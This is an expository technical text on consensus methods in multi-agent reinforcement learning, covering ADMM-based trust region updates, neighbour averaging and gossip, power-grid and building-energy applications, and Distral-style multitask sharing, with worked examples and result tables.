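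Equal limits can also be wasteful when some agents have more to learn than others. In *Multi-Agent Trust Region Policy Optimisation*, Shek, Shi and Tokekar (2026) put a joint constraint on the team in HATRPO, Kuba and colleagues' algorithm for updating agents one at a time. Both versions of their method improved HATRPO's final performance by more than 22.5%.

### Updates over communication links

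Li and He's algorithm has no central step. The agents form a network and exchange messages only with their neighbours. For each link between agents i and j, and each recorded action, the algorithm introduces two auxiliary variables with the constraints

log Rᵢ = zᵢ, −log Rⱼ = zⱼ, zᵢ + zⱼ = 0,

which together require the two ratios to be equal. Li and He use logarithms because the updates then have exact formulas. In each ADMM iteration, the algorithm picks one link at random, and the two agents on it update their policies, then the auxiliary variables, then the dual variable y. The dual variable changes by

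y ← y + (ρ/2)(log Rᵢ − log Rⱼ),

so it accumulates the disagreement on that link.

Like ordinary TRPO, the local step treats the log-ratios as linear in the network's weights and the KL divergence as quadratic. Its solution is a TRPO step with altered advantages. If agent i has raised the probability of an action more than its neighbour has, y rises, which lowers agent i's advantage for that action and raises the neighbour's. An agent thus responds to a teammate's interests as if they were part of its own reward.

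With these formulas, a local step takes little computation. Agents do not need new experience for each ADMM iteration, because all the iterations in one policy update reuse the same recorded experience.

The update always moves the weights the full distance that the KL limit allows, which is the exact solution only if the limit is binding. If the penalty on disagreement favours a shorter move, the agent overshoots.

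The linear approximation also replaces the product of ratios with a sum, so the objective no longer includes the effect of two agents changing at once. In the game where the reward is the product of two random numbers, simultaneous steps of one unit made the team worse off. Under a joint limit of 0.003, a value that Li and He used, each mean moves by only about 0.055, and the expected reward improves from −0.0625 to about −0.038. Small steps therefore prevent the harm that the full product would have guarded against.

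But keeping the product can give the advantage estimates high variance, as Le and Ta found with HAPPO, a variant of HATRPO based on PPO. Agents that update late in the sequence must weight their data by the product of all the earlier agents' ratios. When they trained a simulated humanoid with 17 agents, the variance of the estimates reached about one million. Le and Ta limit the variance by clipping.

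### Results on two team games

Li and He tested the method on two simulated games, which they modified so that only some agents received the main reward. In cooperative navigation, only agent 1 received a reward for how well the team covered the landmarks. The others received only penalties for collisions. In treasure collection, hunters gather coloured treasures and take them to banks of the matching colour. The banks received the reward for this and a penalty when hunters were far from treasure, while the hunters received only collision penalties.

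Each agent communicated with its two neighbours in a ring. Li and He ran every experiment with five random seeds, and each run had 500 policy updates of 10,000 simulated steps. They compared the method with centralised TRPO and with independent TRPO, in which each agent maximises only its own reward.

Centralised training found a nearly optimal solution to three-agent navigation, where it did better than the consensus method. The two performed about equally well on the other three tasks. Independent training did poorly on all four tasks, and in treasure collection it got worse over time. The hunters learned to avoid collisions by moving far apart, and some left the area.

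The consensus method needed a lot of communication to achieve this. The table gives the number of ADMM iterations per policy update and the average number for each link of the ring. It also gives the number of log-ratios that each of the two agents must send in one iteration, which is one for every agent's action at each of the 10,000 steps.

| Task | Agents | ADMM iterations | Iterations per link | Log-ratios per message |
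|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 3 | 100 | 33 | 30,000 |
| Navigation | 6 | 150 | 25 | 60,000 |
| Treasure collection | 8 | 200 | 25 | 80,000 |
| Treasure collection | 12 | 500 | 42 | 120,000 |

With 12 agents, one policy update requires the agents to exchange about 120 million numbers in total. Each message is larger than the policy network, which had two hidden layers of 128 units and so a few tens of thousands of weights. Sending the weights instead would not solve the problem, because agents with different observations have networks with different inputs.

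Li and He conclude that performance does not deteriorate as teams grow. Their results support this up to 12 agents, but they used more ADMM iterations for larger teams. They also kept δ/N fixed within each game, at 0.003 for navigation and 0.001 for treasure collection, so the steps did not shrink with more agents.

The comparison does not show whether agreement on policies caused the improvement. Independent hunters had no reason to collect treasure because they received no reward for it, and a simpler change might have given them one. *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Under Constrained Communications* (2026) notes that agents with local rewards can first use a consensus protocol to calculate the team's average reward. Each agent could then train its own policy on that average, with the agents exchanging a few numbers per step. Li and He did not test this. The games also did little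 to test the approximation for partial observation, because each agent saw its teammates' positions and nearly everything else that mattered.

### What the messages reveal

Li and He describe the method as privacy-preserving because agents share only ratios, not their observations, rewards or network weights. The raw data do stay private, but a neighbour can still learn a good deal.

To calculate the ratio for a joint action, an agent must know what every teammate did, including those with whom it has no link. In the 12-agent game, this comes to 110,000 actions by other agents per policy update. Li and He argue that this is not restrictive, since many decentralised algorithms assume it and seeing an agent's actions does not reveal its policy, which also depends on private observations. Sharing actions may be acceptable for robots in plain view of each other, but it is less so in electronic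 commerce, one of the fields whose privacy needs Li and He cite, where the actions could be a company's bids or purchases.

The ratios also carry information about rewards. In the simplest case, the policies are tables with a separate entry for each action, and the auxiliary and dual variables start at zero. The first log-ratio that agent i sends about an action of agent j is then proportional to agent i's average advantage when agent j takes that action. This tells agent j how its own actions rank by their benefit to agent i, but not the scale of that benefit. With a neural network, the message carries a less exact version of the same information. Li and He prove no limit on what a neighbour could infer.

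Some leakage is unavoidable, because a team cannot maximise the sum of its members' rewards unless the members reveal some information about them. *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) explicitly describes this leakage in another method, where each agent fits a model of the reward to its own data and gains information about the others' encoded rewards by exchanging model parameters.

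Li and He's method does not need a central computer to collect the global state, the team's reward or shared network parameters, according to the journal version, *Multiagent Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2024).

### Copies of the joint policy in a power grid

Agents can also agree on estimates of future reward. In *Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents* (2018), each agent has a private reward and trains its own policy, and neighbours exchange messages only to agree on the critic, which produces these estimates. Li and He object that methods requiring agreement on either the critic or the policy also require agents to know the full state.

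In a power grid that requirement may be reasonable. *Consensus Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Volt-VAR Control in Power Distribution Networks*, by Gao, Wang and Yu, gives each agent one device that affects voltage, such as a transformer with adjustable settings or a bank of capacitors. Every agent sees the power entering or leaving every point in the network, but its reward covers only the lines and voltages that its own meters measure. Each agent keeps its own copies of the joint policy and the value function, which gives the expected return from each state. The largest of the three test grids had eight devices and more than three million joint actions. The policy network handles these by having a separate group of outputs for each device.

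As in the button game, an agent cannot observe the results of its own copy until the copies agree. Gao and colleagues avoid the problem with an equation that the best policy and value function must satisfy for every action in every state, whichever policy chose that action:

v(s) − γE[v(s′)] + α log π(a|s) = r(s, a).

Here s′ is the next state and α sets how much the method rewards a policy for staying random, which helps it explore. Each agent adjusts its copies to minimise the squared error between the left side and its own reward on recorded data. If all the copies are equal, the best single fit to several private rewards is their average. With rewards of 2 and 6, (x − 2)² + (x − 6)² is lowest at x = 4. The agents can therefore learn from the team's average reward without any of them calculating it.

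The copies must agree in their outputs, but their weights can differ. In each update, an agent collects its neighbours' values and action probabilities for a batch of only 16 recorded situations. Gao and colleagues prove that if the networks are continuous and the sampling can reach every situation, copies with zero average disagreement agree everywhere.

Gao and colleagues use a fixed penalty weight instead of updating dual variables because they found it worked well. A fixed penalty does not make the copies agree fully when the rewards differ. In the example above, adding a penalty of ½(x₁ − x₂)² to each agent's error gives x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 5. The average is correct, but half of the original gap remains. Gao and colleagues measured costs and voltage violations but not the remaining disagreement.

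The tests used simulated grids with 4, 34 and 123 connection points and a year of electricity readings from about 5,000 London customers. Across five runs on each grid, the method reached about the same hourly reward and level of voltage violations as a single agent controlling every device. It sent far less data than an ADMM method that exchanged all the network weights, and its traffic did not increase with grid size.

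Holding a copy of the whole team's policy also helps when equipment fails. Gao and colleagues simulated failures that occurred about once a week and lasted about five hours on average. When a broken link cut an agent off from part of the grid, the agent filled in the missing power readings with historical averages and drew the other devices' likely settings from its copy of the joint policy. Performance fell negligibly unless a failure took a long time to clear.

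### Agreeing on a price

If agents interact only through a shared resource, they need to agree on much less. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus*, by Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, studies buildings with solar panels and batteries that draw on the same electricity grid. Each building minimises its own costs, but their total average consumption must stay below a limit c. With a multiplier λ on the limit, the problem splits into one for each building:

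maximise (own reward) − λ · (own consumption).

The multiplier acts as an extra price on electricity, as in dual decomposition. Each building trains a policy that takes the price as an input, so it learns in advance how to respond to any price from 0 to 15. The policies can differ between buildings. After training, each building raises its copy of the price when it consumes more than an equal share of the limit, c/N, and lowers it when it consumes less. It then moves its copy towards the average of its neighbours' copies.

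The averaging matters because a building with high demand may always need more than an equal share. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues tested seven buildings, two of which had twice the demand of the others, with a limit of 27% of peak demand. When the buildings did not exchange prices, the prices of the two high-demand buildings rose to the maximum of 15, and the group met the limit only by postponing some demand indefinitely. When they exchanged prices, the copies converged and the buildings met both the limit and their demand.

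The team also compared this method with an ideal controller that knew the total consumption at every step. Over ten paired runs, consumption averaged 44.89 kWh under both methods, against a limit of 47.14, and the costs differed by 0.086%. The average prices differed more, at 1.49 for the buildings and 2.11 for the controller. One possible reason is that repeated averaging with neighbours gives more weight to buildings with more neighbours, so the common price reflects a weighted total of consumption. In another network, the weighted total might meet the limit while the real total exceeded it. The weighting made no practical difference in this test, where consumption responded most strongly to prices between about 7.5 and 9, far above either average.

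Making the price an input to the policy also mattered. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues trained 414 policies with fixed values for two multipliers, one for the shared limit and one for each building's own unmet demand. Only seven of these policies met the limit without letting postponed demand grow.

Buildings of the same type can share a policy, so the team trained only two policies, which took under 27 minutes in total. The team used these policies for groups of up to 1,000 buildings, and the running time grew in proportion to the number of buildings.

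This approach requires that no agent's actions change another agent's state and that rewards and consumption add up across agents. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues list electric-vehicle charging and water networks as other possible applications. They exclude cooperative navigation and pursuit, where agreeing on a price would not ensure that the agents coordinate their movements.

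## Can messages between neighbours replace the central step?

The three-step form of ADMM needs a central computer to average the copies. Li and He's method avoids this, but its messages are very large. Agents with the same network design can instead average their weights by exchanging messages only with their neighbours.

### Averaging on a network

Suppose each agent i holds a number xᵢ. In each round it replaces that number with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours':

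xᵢ ← Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ

Each agent's mixing weights wᵢⱼ must sum to 1, so that agents that already agree stay in agreement. The weights that the whole group gives to any one agent's number must also sum to 1, so that the total, and therefore the mean, never changes. If messages can pass between any two agents, directly or through others, and every agent gives some weight to its own number, all the numbers converge to the mean.

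A common choice is the Metropolis weights, wᵢⱼ = 1/(1 + max(dᵢ, dⱼ)), where dᵢ is the number of neighbours agent i has. Agent i gives the remaining weight to its own number. It needs to know only how many neighbours each of its neighbours has, which takes one extra exchange. Shorinwa and colleagues write that these weights are only slightly worse than the best possible ones, which require knowledge of the whole network.

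Taking a plain average of each agent's own number and its neighbours' numbers breaks the second condition. If three agents in a line hold 0, 7 and 0, plain averaging converges to 3 instead of the mean, 2.33, because the middle agent's number gets more weight.

In a ring of four agents, every Metropolis weight is 1/3. If one agent starts with 12 and the others with 0, the rounds are:

| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 |
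|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| 3 | 3.11 | 3.11 | 2.67 | 3.11 |

The largest distance from the mean, which is 3, falls from 9 to 3, then to 1 and 0.33. Larger rings converge much more slowly because information needs many rounds to travel from one side to the other. In a ring of N agents, each round leaves at most a fraction (1 + 2 cos(2π/N))/3 of the disagreement.

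| Network | Share left after each round | Rounds to cut disagreement to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Ring of 4 | 33% | 5 |
| Ring of 10 | 87% | 34 |
| Ring of 30 | 98.5% | 314 |
| Any size, every pair linked | 0% | 1 |

In gossip, only two agents average at a time, and both move to the midpoint of their numbers. In the ring of four, agents 1 and 2 would move to 6, then agents 2 and 3 would move to 3, and finally agents 4 and 1 would move to 3, so all four would hold the same number. Random pairs seldom come in such a convenient order, so random gossip usually takes longer.

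### Averaging while learning

The simplest way to train with neighbour averaging is distributed stochastic gradient descent (DSGD). In each round an agent averages its weights with its neighbours' and then takes a step of size α down the slope of its own cost. Shorinwa and colleagues explain that a constant step size misses the joint optimum because the agents' slopes sum to zero there, but each agent follows only its own slope and so moves away. In the earlier example with costs x²/2 and 3(x − 4)²/2, mixing weights of 1/2 and α = 0.1, the agents' copies of x settle at 2.61 and 3.13 instead of 3. A step size that shrinks over time removes the error but slows learning.

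Gradient tracking keeps the step size constant and gives each agent a running estimate yᵢ of the team's average slope. The estimate starts as the agent's own slope. In each round the agent averages it with its neighbours' estimates, then adds the change in its own slope since the last round. The average of the estimates therefore equals the average of the slopes. Agents step along yᵢ, which is zero for all of them at the joint optimum. Each agent sends both its weights and its estimate, which doubles the size of the messages.

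### ADMM on each link

DiNNO, the algorithm of Yu and colleagues, keeps the dual variables of ADMM but gives every link its own consensus variable. If robots i and j share a link, the constraints are θᵢ = zᵢⱼ and θⱼ = zᵢⱼ. Each constraint has a dual variable, aᵢⱼ for robot i and aⱼᵢ for robot j, and a penalty weight, written as 2ρ for convenience.

The central step for a link then averages only two copies. The two dual variables start at zero and always cancel, so the result is the midpoint zᵢⱼ = (θᵢ + θⱼ)/2, which either robot can calculate after one exchange. The dual step is

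aᵢⱼ ← aᵢⱼ + 2ρ(θᵢ − zᵢⱼ) = aᵢⱼ + ρ(θᵢ − θⱼ).

In robot i's local step, the dual variables for all its links multiply the same weights θ, so only their sum pᵢ matters. Each robot therefore stores one extra vector, however many neighbours it has. A round consists of sending θᵢ to the neighbours and then two updates, in which the sums run over the neighbours j:

pᵢ ← pᵢ + ρ Σⱼ (θᵢ − θⱼ)

θᵢ ← argmin fᵢ(θ) + pᵢ·θ + ρ Σⱼ ‖θ − (θᵢ + θⱼ)/2‖²

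With ρ = 1 and both copies starting at 0, the two-agent example gives:

| Round | p₁ | θ₁ | θ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.4 |
| 2 | −2.4 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 3 | −3.2 | 2.4 | 2.56 |
| 4 | −3.36 | 2.77 | 2.72 |
| limit | −3 | 3 | 3 |

The second dual variable, p₂, is always −p₁, and the limits match those of ordinary ADMM.

For neural networks, Yu and colleagues replace the exact minimisation with a few steps, typically between 2 and 10, of an ordinary optimiser on small random batches of data, starting from the current weights. Their convergence proof covers only convex costs, so the evidence that the method works for policies is experimental.

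### Three pursuers

The reinforcement-learning experiment is the pursuit game with three robots and a faster evader. The pursuers lose reward in proportion to their distance from the evader and gain a large reward for catching it. Each robot trained its own copies of a policy network and a critic with PPO, using only its own experience, and updated them after every ten 200-step episodes. The researchers ran each method five times.

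After about 10 million environment steps, DiNNO reached the same average reward as a PPO policy trained centrally on all three robots' experience. DSGD and the gradient-tracking baseline, DSGT, did not appear to learn a policy that earned a positive reward.

The simulated robots could all communicate with one another, so the experiment did not test a sparse network. With every pair linked, one round of Metropolis averaging gives the exact mean, so slow mixing probably did not cause the baselines' failure. The optimiser may have contributed. In Yu and colleagues' other two experiments, DiNNO's local steps used Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, whereas both baselines follow plain gradients. In the pursuit game, DSGT's gradients exploded until the researchers gave its critic a learning rate of 0.00001, a thousandth of the rate for its policy. Yu and colleagues did not test averaging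 with the same local optimiser but without dual variables, so the result does not show how much the dual variables helped.

The evidence for sparse communication networks comes from the other two experiments. In the test where each robot held pictures of only one digit, DiNNO matched the accuracy of central training whether the robots were fully linked, linked in a ring or linked in either of two random networks, all with the same settings. In the other, seven simulated robots moved through a building and trained a neural network to represent its floor plan from laser scans. Robots could communicate only when they were close enough, so links came and went, although the communication network always stayed connected. DiNNO again matched central training, while both baselines produced incoherent maps. Neither experiment trained a policy, where the training data change as the policy changes.

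Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoL*, note that DiNNO may need more communication rounds than gradient tracking. Their method combines gradient tracking with several local steps. Each robot approximately minimises

fᵢ(θ) + (yᵢ − gᵢ)·θ + (μ/2)‖θ − θᵢ‖²,

where gᵢ is the slope of its own cost at its current weights θᵢ and μ limits how far it moves. At θᵢ the slope of this expression is yᵢ, the estimate of the team's slope. A robot whose estimate is correct therefore stops only where the team's cost is flat, so the correction yᵢ − gᵢ does the work of a dual variable. If the robots' costs curve in similar ways, each round also approximates a step of Newton's method, which uses curvature to move more directly to the minimum.

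Huang and colleagues report that, on three multi-robot learning tasks, their method matched the accuracy of existing methods with fewer rounds and less data sent in total. The advantage was clearest when the robots held different kinds of data or the links changed. Solving the local problem more exactly did not always help, because with many local steps each robot overfitted to its own data.

### Learning when to average

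In Chen and colleagues' method, each agent improves its policy and critic using its own reward, then averages the weights of both with those of other agents. The method uses no dual variables or gradient estimates. They apply it to homogeneous games, where all agents can share one policy without lowering the best achievable return. In their practical version, agents also average less often.

After each episode, every agent chooses whether to average and, if so, with which single agent. It learns both choices with a bandit algorithm, which tries the options and gradually favours those followed by a high team return compared with the last ten episodes on record. To discourage communication, Chen and colleagues also give an agent that has averaged often in recent episodes less credit for a good return, and a larger penalty for a bad one, when it learns the first choice.

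The critics also need information about other agents, so each agent has a small network that selects which of its ten nearest teammates share their observations and actions with its critic. When limited to about half of these teammates, the network in the 15-agent navigation task learned to choose mainly the nearest five.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks: covering landmarks, pushing a large ball to a target and catching prey. Full communication, where all agents exchange everything with each other, beat independent learning by a wide margin in all three. The learned method performed about as well as full communication in several tasks, although its agents averaged their weights roughly 95% less often. The probability that an agent chose to average fell from about 50% early in training to less than 10%. Choosing partners at random, with the same amount of communication,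 did significantly worse in almost every task and barely beat independent learning in the pushing task.

That comparison changed two things at once, because the random baseline also chose at random whose observations to share. When Chen and colleagues kept the learned sharing of observations and varied only the averaging of weights, the bandit's advantage was less clear. With 15 agents, it beat random choice in the prey task but did no better in navigation. Another rule, which picked the agent whose critic had differed most at the last contact, performed much like random choice.

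This method reduces communication, but it does not show that agents can train over a sparse network, because any agent could choose any other as a partner, which assumes that messages can reach everyone. The agents also share raw observations, which removes one of the main reasons for avoiding central training.

### Agreeing on values as well as weights

Varela, Sardinha and Melo (2025), in *Networked Agents in the Dark*, keep observations private and use the network to determine which agents can communicate. In their experiments, only one randomly chosen link is open in each round, so averaging becomes gossip between two agents.

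Averaging critics is not enough when agents see different things and receive different rewards. Even with equal weights, two critics with different inputs estimate different values, and neither value covers the whole team. In the tag task, three predators chase a faster prey and only the one that catches it receives a reward, so a predator that learns from its own reward alone gets no credit for helping.

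The method therefore adds a round of agreement on the values themselves:

1. For every step of an episode, each agent estimates the return as its own reward plus the discounted value its critic gives to the next observation.
2. The agents average these estimates over five rounds of gossip.
3. Each agent trains its critic to predict the averaged estimates, and its policy to favour actions that led to higher ones.
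4. Every ten episodes, the agents also average the weights of their critics and policies over five rounds.

Five rounds do not produce exact agreement. With three agents and one random link per round, the expected squared disagreement halves each round, so about 3% remains after five. With four agents, about 13% remains.

Three of the six tasks were versions of a foraging game in which agents must sometimes combine their strength to collect fruit. The table shows the best average return during training over ten runs. "Critics only" is the version of the 2018 method for networked agents that also learns a model of the team's reward.

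| Task | Centralised | Varela and colleagues | Critics only | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, easy | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Foraging, medium | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Foraging, hard | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Guarding a target | 17.39 | 17.68 | 16.46 | 16.30 |
| Covering landmarks | −92.19 | −91.96 | −93.49 | −94.39 |
| Tag | 26.63 | 26.09 | 19.63 | 19.10 |

The method was the best, or not significantly different from the best, in five of the six tasks. Averaging only the critics did worse than independent learning in all three foraging games. In tag, adding the averaged estimates produced a large improvement.

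The same idea gave weaker results with Q-learning. Independent learners matched or beat this version in all three tasks outside foraging, and in tag a centralised method scored 23.27 against its 15.77. In the foraging games, averaging the estimates made Q-learning worse, and only averaging the weights helped.

Varela and colleagues also report beating Chen and colleagues' method, but they did not run it because its code was not public. They instead ran PIC, the centralised algorithm that the method builds on, and argue that PIC's performance is an upper limit for the method. PIC scored 0.48 in the easy foraging game, where independent Q-learners scored 0.86, so the comparison is weak evidence of how Chen and colleagues' method would have performed.

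### What the agents send

| Method | What an agent sends | How often | Links in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Weights | After every 2 to 10 local steps | All pairs for the policy; sparse or changing for the other tasks |
| Huang and colleagues | Weights and gradient estimates | After several local steps | Included changing networks |
| Chen and colleagues | Weights; observations and actions | Weights after fewer than 10% of episodes late in training | Any agent could reach any other |
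| Varela and colleagues | Value estimates; weights | Estimates every episode, weights every tenth | One random link per round |

*Consensus-based Decentralized Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Random Access Network Optimization* (2025), which trains devices that share a wireless channel, finds that centralised training requires exchanging more parameters than its own neighbour averaging does.

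Messages can reveal private information even when agents keep their observations to themselves. In Varela and colleagues' method, an agent's first message in each episode contains its own unaveraged estimates, which reflect its private rewards.

Communication can take far longer than computation. Shorinwa and colleagues ran the neighbour-only form of ADMM on three small computers with low-power radios, solving a regression problem with 32 variables. Each round took about 5.5 seconds, of which calculation took about 15 microseconds. The full run of 250 rounds lasted about 23 minutes. The networks in the pursuit game had roughly 19,000 weights, and sending them over the same radios would take close to an hour per round. Shorinwa and colleagues expect a fast modern wireless network to remove most of this delay.

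### When links fail

Averaging tolerates missing links well. According to *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the usual condition is that the links that appear over time together connect all the agents, even if the network is disconnected at any given moment. Varela and colleagues' experiments meet this condition, because every pair of agents has the same chance of getting the open link.

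ADMM is more fragile, particularly when a message gets through in only one direction. The dual variables must sum to zero, which holds because agent i adds ρ(θᵢ − θⱼ) and agent j adds its negative. If only one agent receives the other's weights, only that agent updates its dual variable, and later rounds preserve the error. Suppose that in round 2 of the two-agent example the first agent receives the second's copy but the second receives nothing. The first sets p₁ to −2.4, while p₂ stays at 0. If every later message arrives, the copies still agree eventually, but on 3.6 instead of 3. Both agents must therefore skip the dual update when either message is lost, which requires them to confirm receipt.

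Shorinwa and colleagues simulated 20 drones jointly estimating the path of a vehicle, with communication links dropped at random in every round, and averaged the results over 50 trials. Occasional losses had little effect on any of the four methods they tested. At high rates of loss, gradient tracking still worked, and it was the only method that could handle links failing in one direction. ADMM converged only with a carefully chosen ρ and took orders of magnitude more computing time. In a similar test with ten drones and no losses, ADMM had needed about a quarter as many rounds as gradient tracking.

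Some of ADMM's extra computing time came from matrix calculations that the drones could no longer do in advance when their links kept changing. Policy training cannot do these calculations in advance even when links are fixed, so changing links should add less to its computing time. However, the drones' problem was convex, and Yu and colleagues' pursuit experiment did not include lost messages. Robots also have to wait for their neighbours' messages before starting the next round, so a single slow robot can delay the others.

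## What if policies should be similar but not identical?

When agents face related but different tasks, complete agreement may be the wrong goal. *Personalized Federated Reinforcement Learning via Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (Beikmohammadi, Khirirat and Magnússon, 2026) gives the example of service robots that work in different buildings. A single policy for the whole fleet can be a compromise that serves every robot poorly. Training can instead penalise disagreement between policies, or require agreement on only part of the policy.

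### A price instead of a constraint

In the two-agent example with costs x²/2 and 3(x − 4)²/2, suppose each agent keeps and uses its own copy, and the only link between the copies is the penalty (ρ/2)(x₁ − x₂)², without dual variables. Setting the slopes of the total cost in x₁ and x₂ to zero gives x₁ = 12ρ/(3 + 4ρ) and x₂ = 12(1 + ρ)/(3 + 4ρ).

| ρ | x₁ | x₂ | Gap | Total cost, without the penalty |
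|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 3.88 | 3.53 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 1.71 | 3.43 | 1.71 | 1.96 |
| 10 | 2.79 | 3.07 | 0.28 | 5.19 |
| 100 | 2.98 | 3.01 | 0.03 | 5.91 |

Raising the weight ρ moves the agents from full independence towards nearly identical policies. The penalty's pull is ρ times the gap between the agents' copies, so it weakens as the copies approach each other. Some gap therefore remains, as in Gao and colleagues' power-grid method. Dual variables would close it.

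In the table, the agents do best with no penalty at all, but only because each knows its own cost exactly. In reinforcement learning, agents estimate their costs from a limited number of noisy trials. Suppose two agents have equally curved costs whose minima lie a distance d apart, and each estimates its own minimum with an independent error of variance σ². If each agent moves a fraction w of the way towards the other's estimate, its expected squared error is

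w²d² + σ²[(1 − w)² + w²].

When d = σ, an agent that relies on its own estimate has an error of σ², and one that takes the plain average has 0.75σ². Moving a third of the way towards the other agent's estimate gives 0.67σ², the lowest possible. If the curvature is 1, a penalty weight of ρ = σ²/d² produces the best w. The weight should therefore be high when agents have little data or similar tasks, and fall as they gather experience. Agents should agree completely only if they have the same optimum (d = 0).

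### Distral

Teh, Bapst and colleagues (2017), in *Distral*, applied a price on disagreement to several tasks at once. Each task i has its own policy πᵢ, and all the tasks are linked to one shared policy π₀. The method maximises the sum, over all tasks, of the expected discounted total of

Rᵢ(s, a) − c_KL log[πᵢ(a|s)/π₀(a|s)] − c_Ent log πᵢ(a|s).

Here Rᵢ is the task's reward. Averaged over the actions that πᵢ chooses, the middle term is c_KL times the KL divergence D(πᵢ‖π₀), so c_KL is the reward lost per unit of divergence. The last term rewards randomness.

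The simplest version alternates between two updates. With π₀ fixed, each task becomes a separate reinforcement-learning problem with a bonus for actions that π₀ makes likely. For a single decision, the solution is

πᵢ(a) ∝ π₀(a)^α · exp(β Rᵢ(a)),

where α = c_KL/(c_KL + c_Ent) and β = 1/(c_KL + c_Ent). With the task policies fixed, the best π₀ in each state is their average, weighted by how often each task visits that state. A neural network approximates this average by learning to imitate the task policies, a process known as distillation. The next round of task training then starts from the improved π₀, so what one task has learned reaches the others. *Building Multi-Task Agentic LLMs via Two-Phase Distillation* (2026) has no such feedback: one language model learns from several expert models, each on its own task, and the experts stay fixed.

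Suppose three tasks each consist of pressing left or right once. The reward is 1 for left in tasks 1 and 2, and 1 for right in task 3. With c_KL = 1, no entropy term and π₀ starting at 50% left, the updates are as follows.

| Round | Tasks 1 and 2 press left | Task 3 presses left | New π₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 58% |
| 2 | 79% | 33% | 64% |
| limit | 94% | 69% | 86% |

The policy for task 3 ends up pressing the wrong button most of the time. If half of the penalty weight goes to entropy instead (c_KL = c_Ent = 0.5), that policy settles at pressing left 32% of the time, and the other two at 78%. Teh and colleagues added the entropy term to prevent a similar problem, in which a policy that solves an easy task early can draw all the others to the same solution before the harder tasks have produced any reward.

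They also tested a faster design that computes each task's policy from two networks, or columns. A shared network gives each action a score h(a|s), a task network gives a correction fᵢ(a|s), and the task policy is proportional to exp(αh + βfᵢ). Training updates both networks together, so anything the shared network learns is immediately available to every task.

### Why match probabilities instead of weights?

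Teh and colleagues compare π₀ to the consensus variable in ADMM, but they place it at the centre of the policies rather than their weights. They argue that individual weights in a deep network have no meaning, and that matching behaviour may explain part of Distral's stability. *System Neural Diversity* (2023) measures differences between agents by their policies' outputs for the same reason. The earlier example of two networks with opposite weights and identical behaviour supports the argument, since a penalty on weights would pull those networks away from what they had learned.

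However, Teh and colleagues did not test a version with a penalty on weights. Their experiments compare a KL penalty with no penalty.

### What Distral achieved

The first test was a grid with two rooms joined by a corridor, where each task had a different goal square. Distral learned much faster than separate policies. The shared policy learned to keep moving in the same direction along the corridor, which is useful for any goal in the far room.

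The main tests used DeepMind Lab, a set of first-person 3D environments. Teh and colleagues compared four versions of Distral with three baselines built on A3C, a 2016 method that trains a policy with many parallel workers. The baselines were a separate policy for each task, one policy for all tasks, and the two-column design without the KL term. They ran each algorithm four times with each of nine combinations of settings, for a total of 36 runs. They trained on each task for 400 million environment steps, or 660 million in the laser-tag games.

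On eight mazes, all versions of Distral learned faster than all three baselines and finished with higher scores. The single A3C policy and the two-column baseline learned well in some runs, but in others they failed or got worse after a good start. Distral also did better on four navigation tasks with maps that changed every episode. On eight laser-tag levels, which differed most from one another, Distral was not significantly better than the best baseline, separate policies. This fits the calculation above, in which the gain from agreement shrinks as the tasks' optima move apart.

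Le and Ta (2023), in *Distill Knowledge in Multi-task Reinforcement Learning with Optimal-Transport Regularization*, repeated the comparison on three small grid worlds, with six runs per method. They added their own method, which needs no shared policy and rewards each task's policy for visiting states and choosing actions close to those of another randomly chosen task. The table gives average returns.

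| Grid world | Separate policies | Distral | Le and Ta's method | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks use one long corridor | 1.5 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 6.4 |
| Goals in different parts of a maze | −0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 7.3 |
| Goals in two disconnected mazes | −7.6 | −4.6 | −3.0 | −2.2 |

The standard deviations are between 1 and 3.5, so the differences in the second row mean little. Sharing helped in the third row even though the tasks had almost nothing in common. These agents sometimes started in the half without their goal, where the best they could do was avoid the walls, which takes the same skill in every task.

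A soft penalty can fail badly if its weight is wrong. *Mastering Multi-Drone Volleyball through Hierarchical Co-Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used a KL penalty to keep each flying skill close to its earlier version while the drones learned to play as a team. With no penalty, the drones won almost no games against the policies from the previous training stage. With a weight of 0.0001 they won more than half, but with a weight of 0.01 performance collapsed.

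### Agreeing on a common basis

The agents can also meet a hard constraint on only part of the policy. El Bsat, Bou Ammar and Taylor (2017), in *Scalable Multitask Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, write the weights of the policy for task t as

θₜ = L sₜ.

Each column of the matrix L is a basic component of control, and the short vector sₜ sets how much of each component task t uses. For a cart that balances a pole, one component might respond to the pole's angle and another to its speed. A longer pole would need a different mixture. A penalty on the size of the entries of sₜ encourages each task to use only a few components.

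El Bsat and colleagues divide the tasks among several machines. Each machine has its own copy of L, and the equality constraint applies only to these copies. Training alternates between two steps:

1. With L fixed, each machine finds the best coefficients for its own tasks, without communicating.
2. With the coefficients fixed, the machines use ADMM over the links of a network to agree on L. They update in a fixed order, and each link has its own dual variable.

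Each policy draws actions from a normal distribution whose mean is linear in θ. The method scores L by how well it reproduces the recorded actions, giving more weight to attempts that earned more reward. This objective is quadratic in L, so the local step has an exact solution. The messages contain only L, whose size does not depend on the number of tasks.

The constraint on L is needed because many bases give the same policies. For example, doubling L and halving every coefficient leaves the policies unchanged. Machines that trained alone could therefore learn equivalent policies with incompatible bases.

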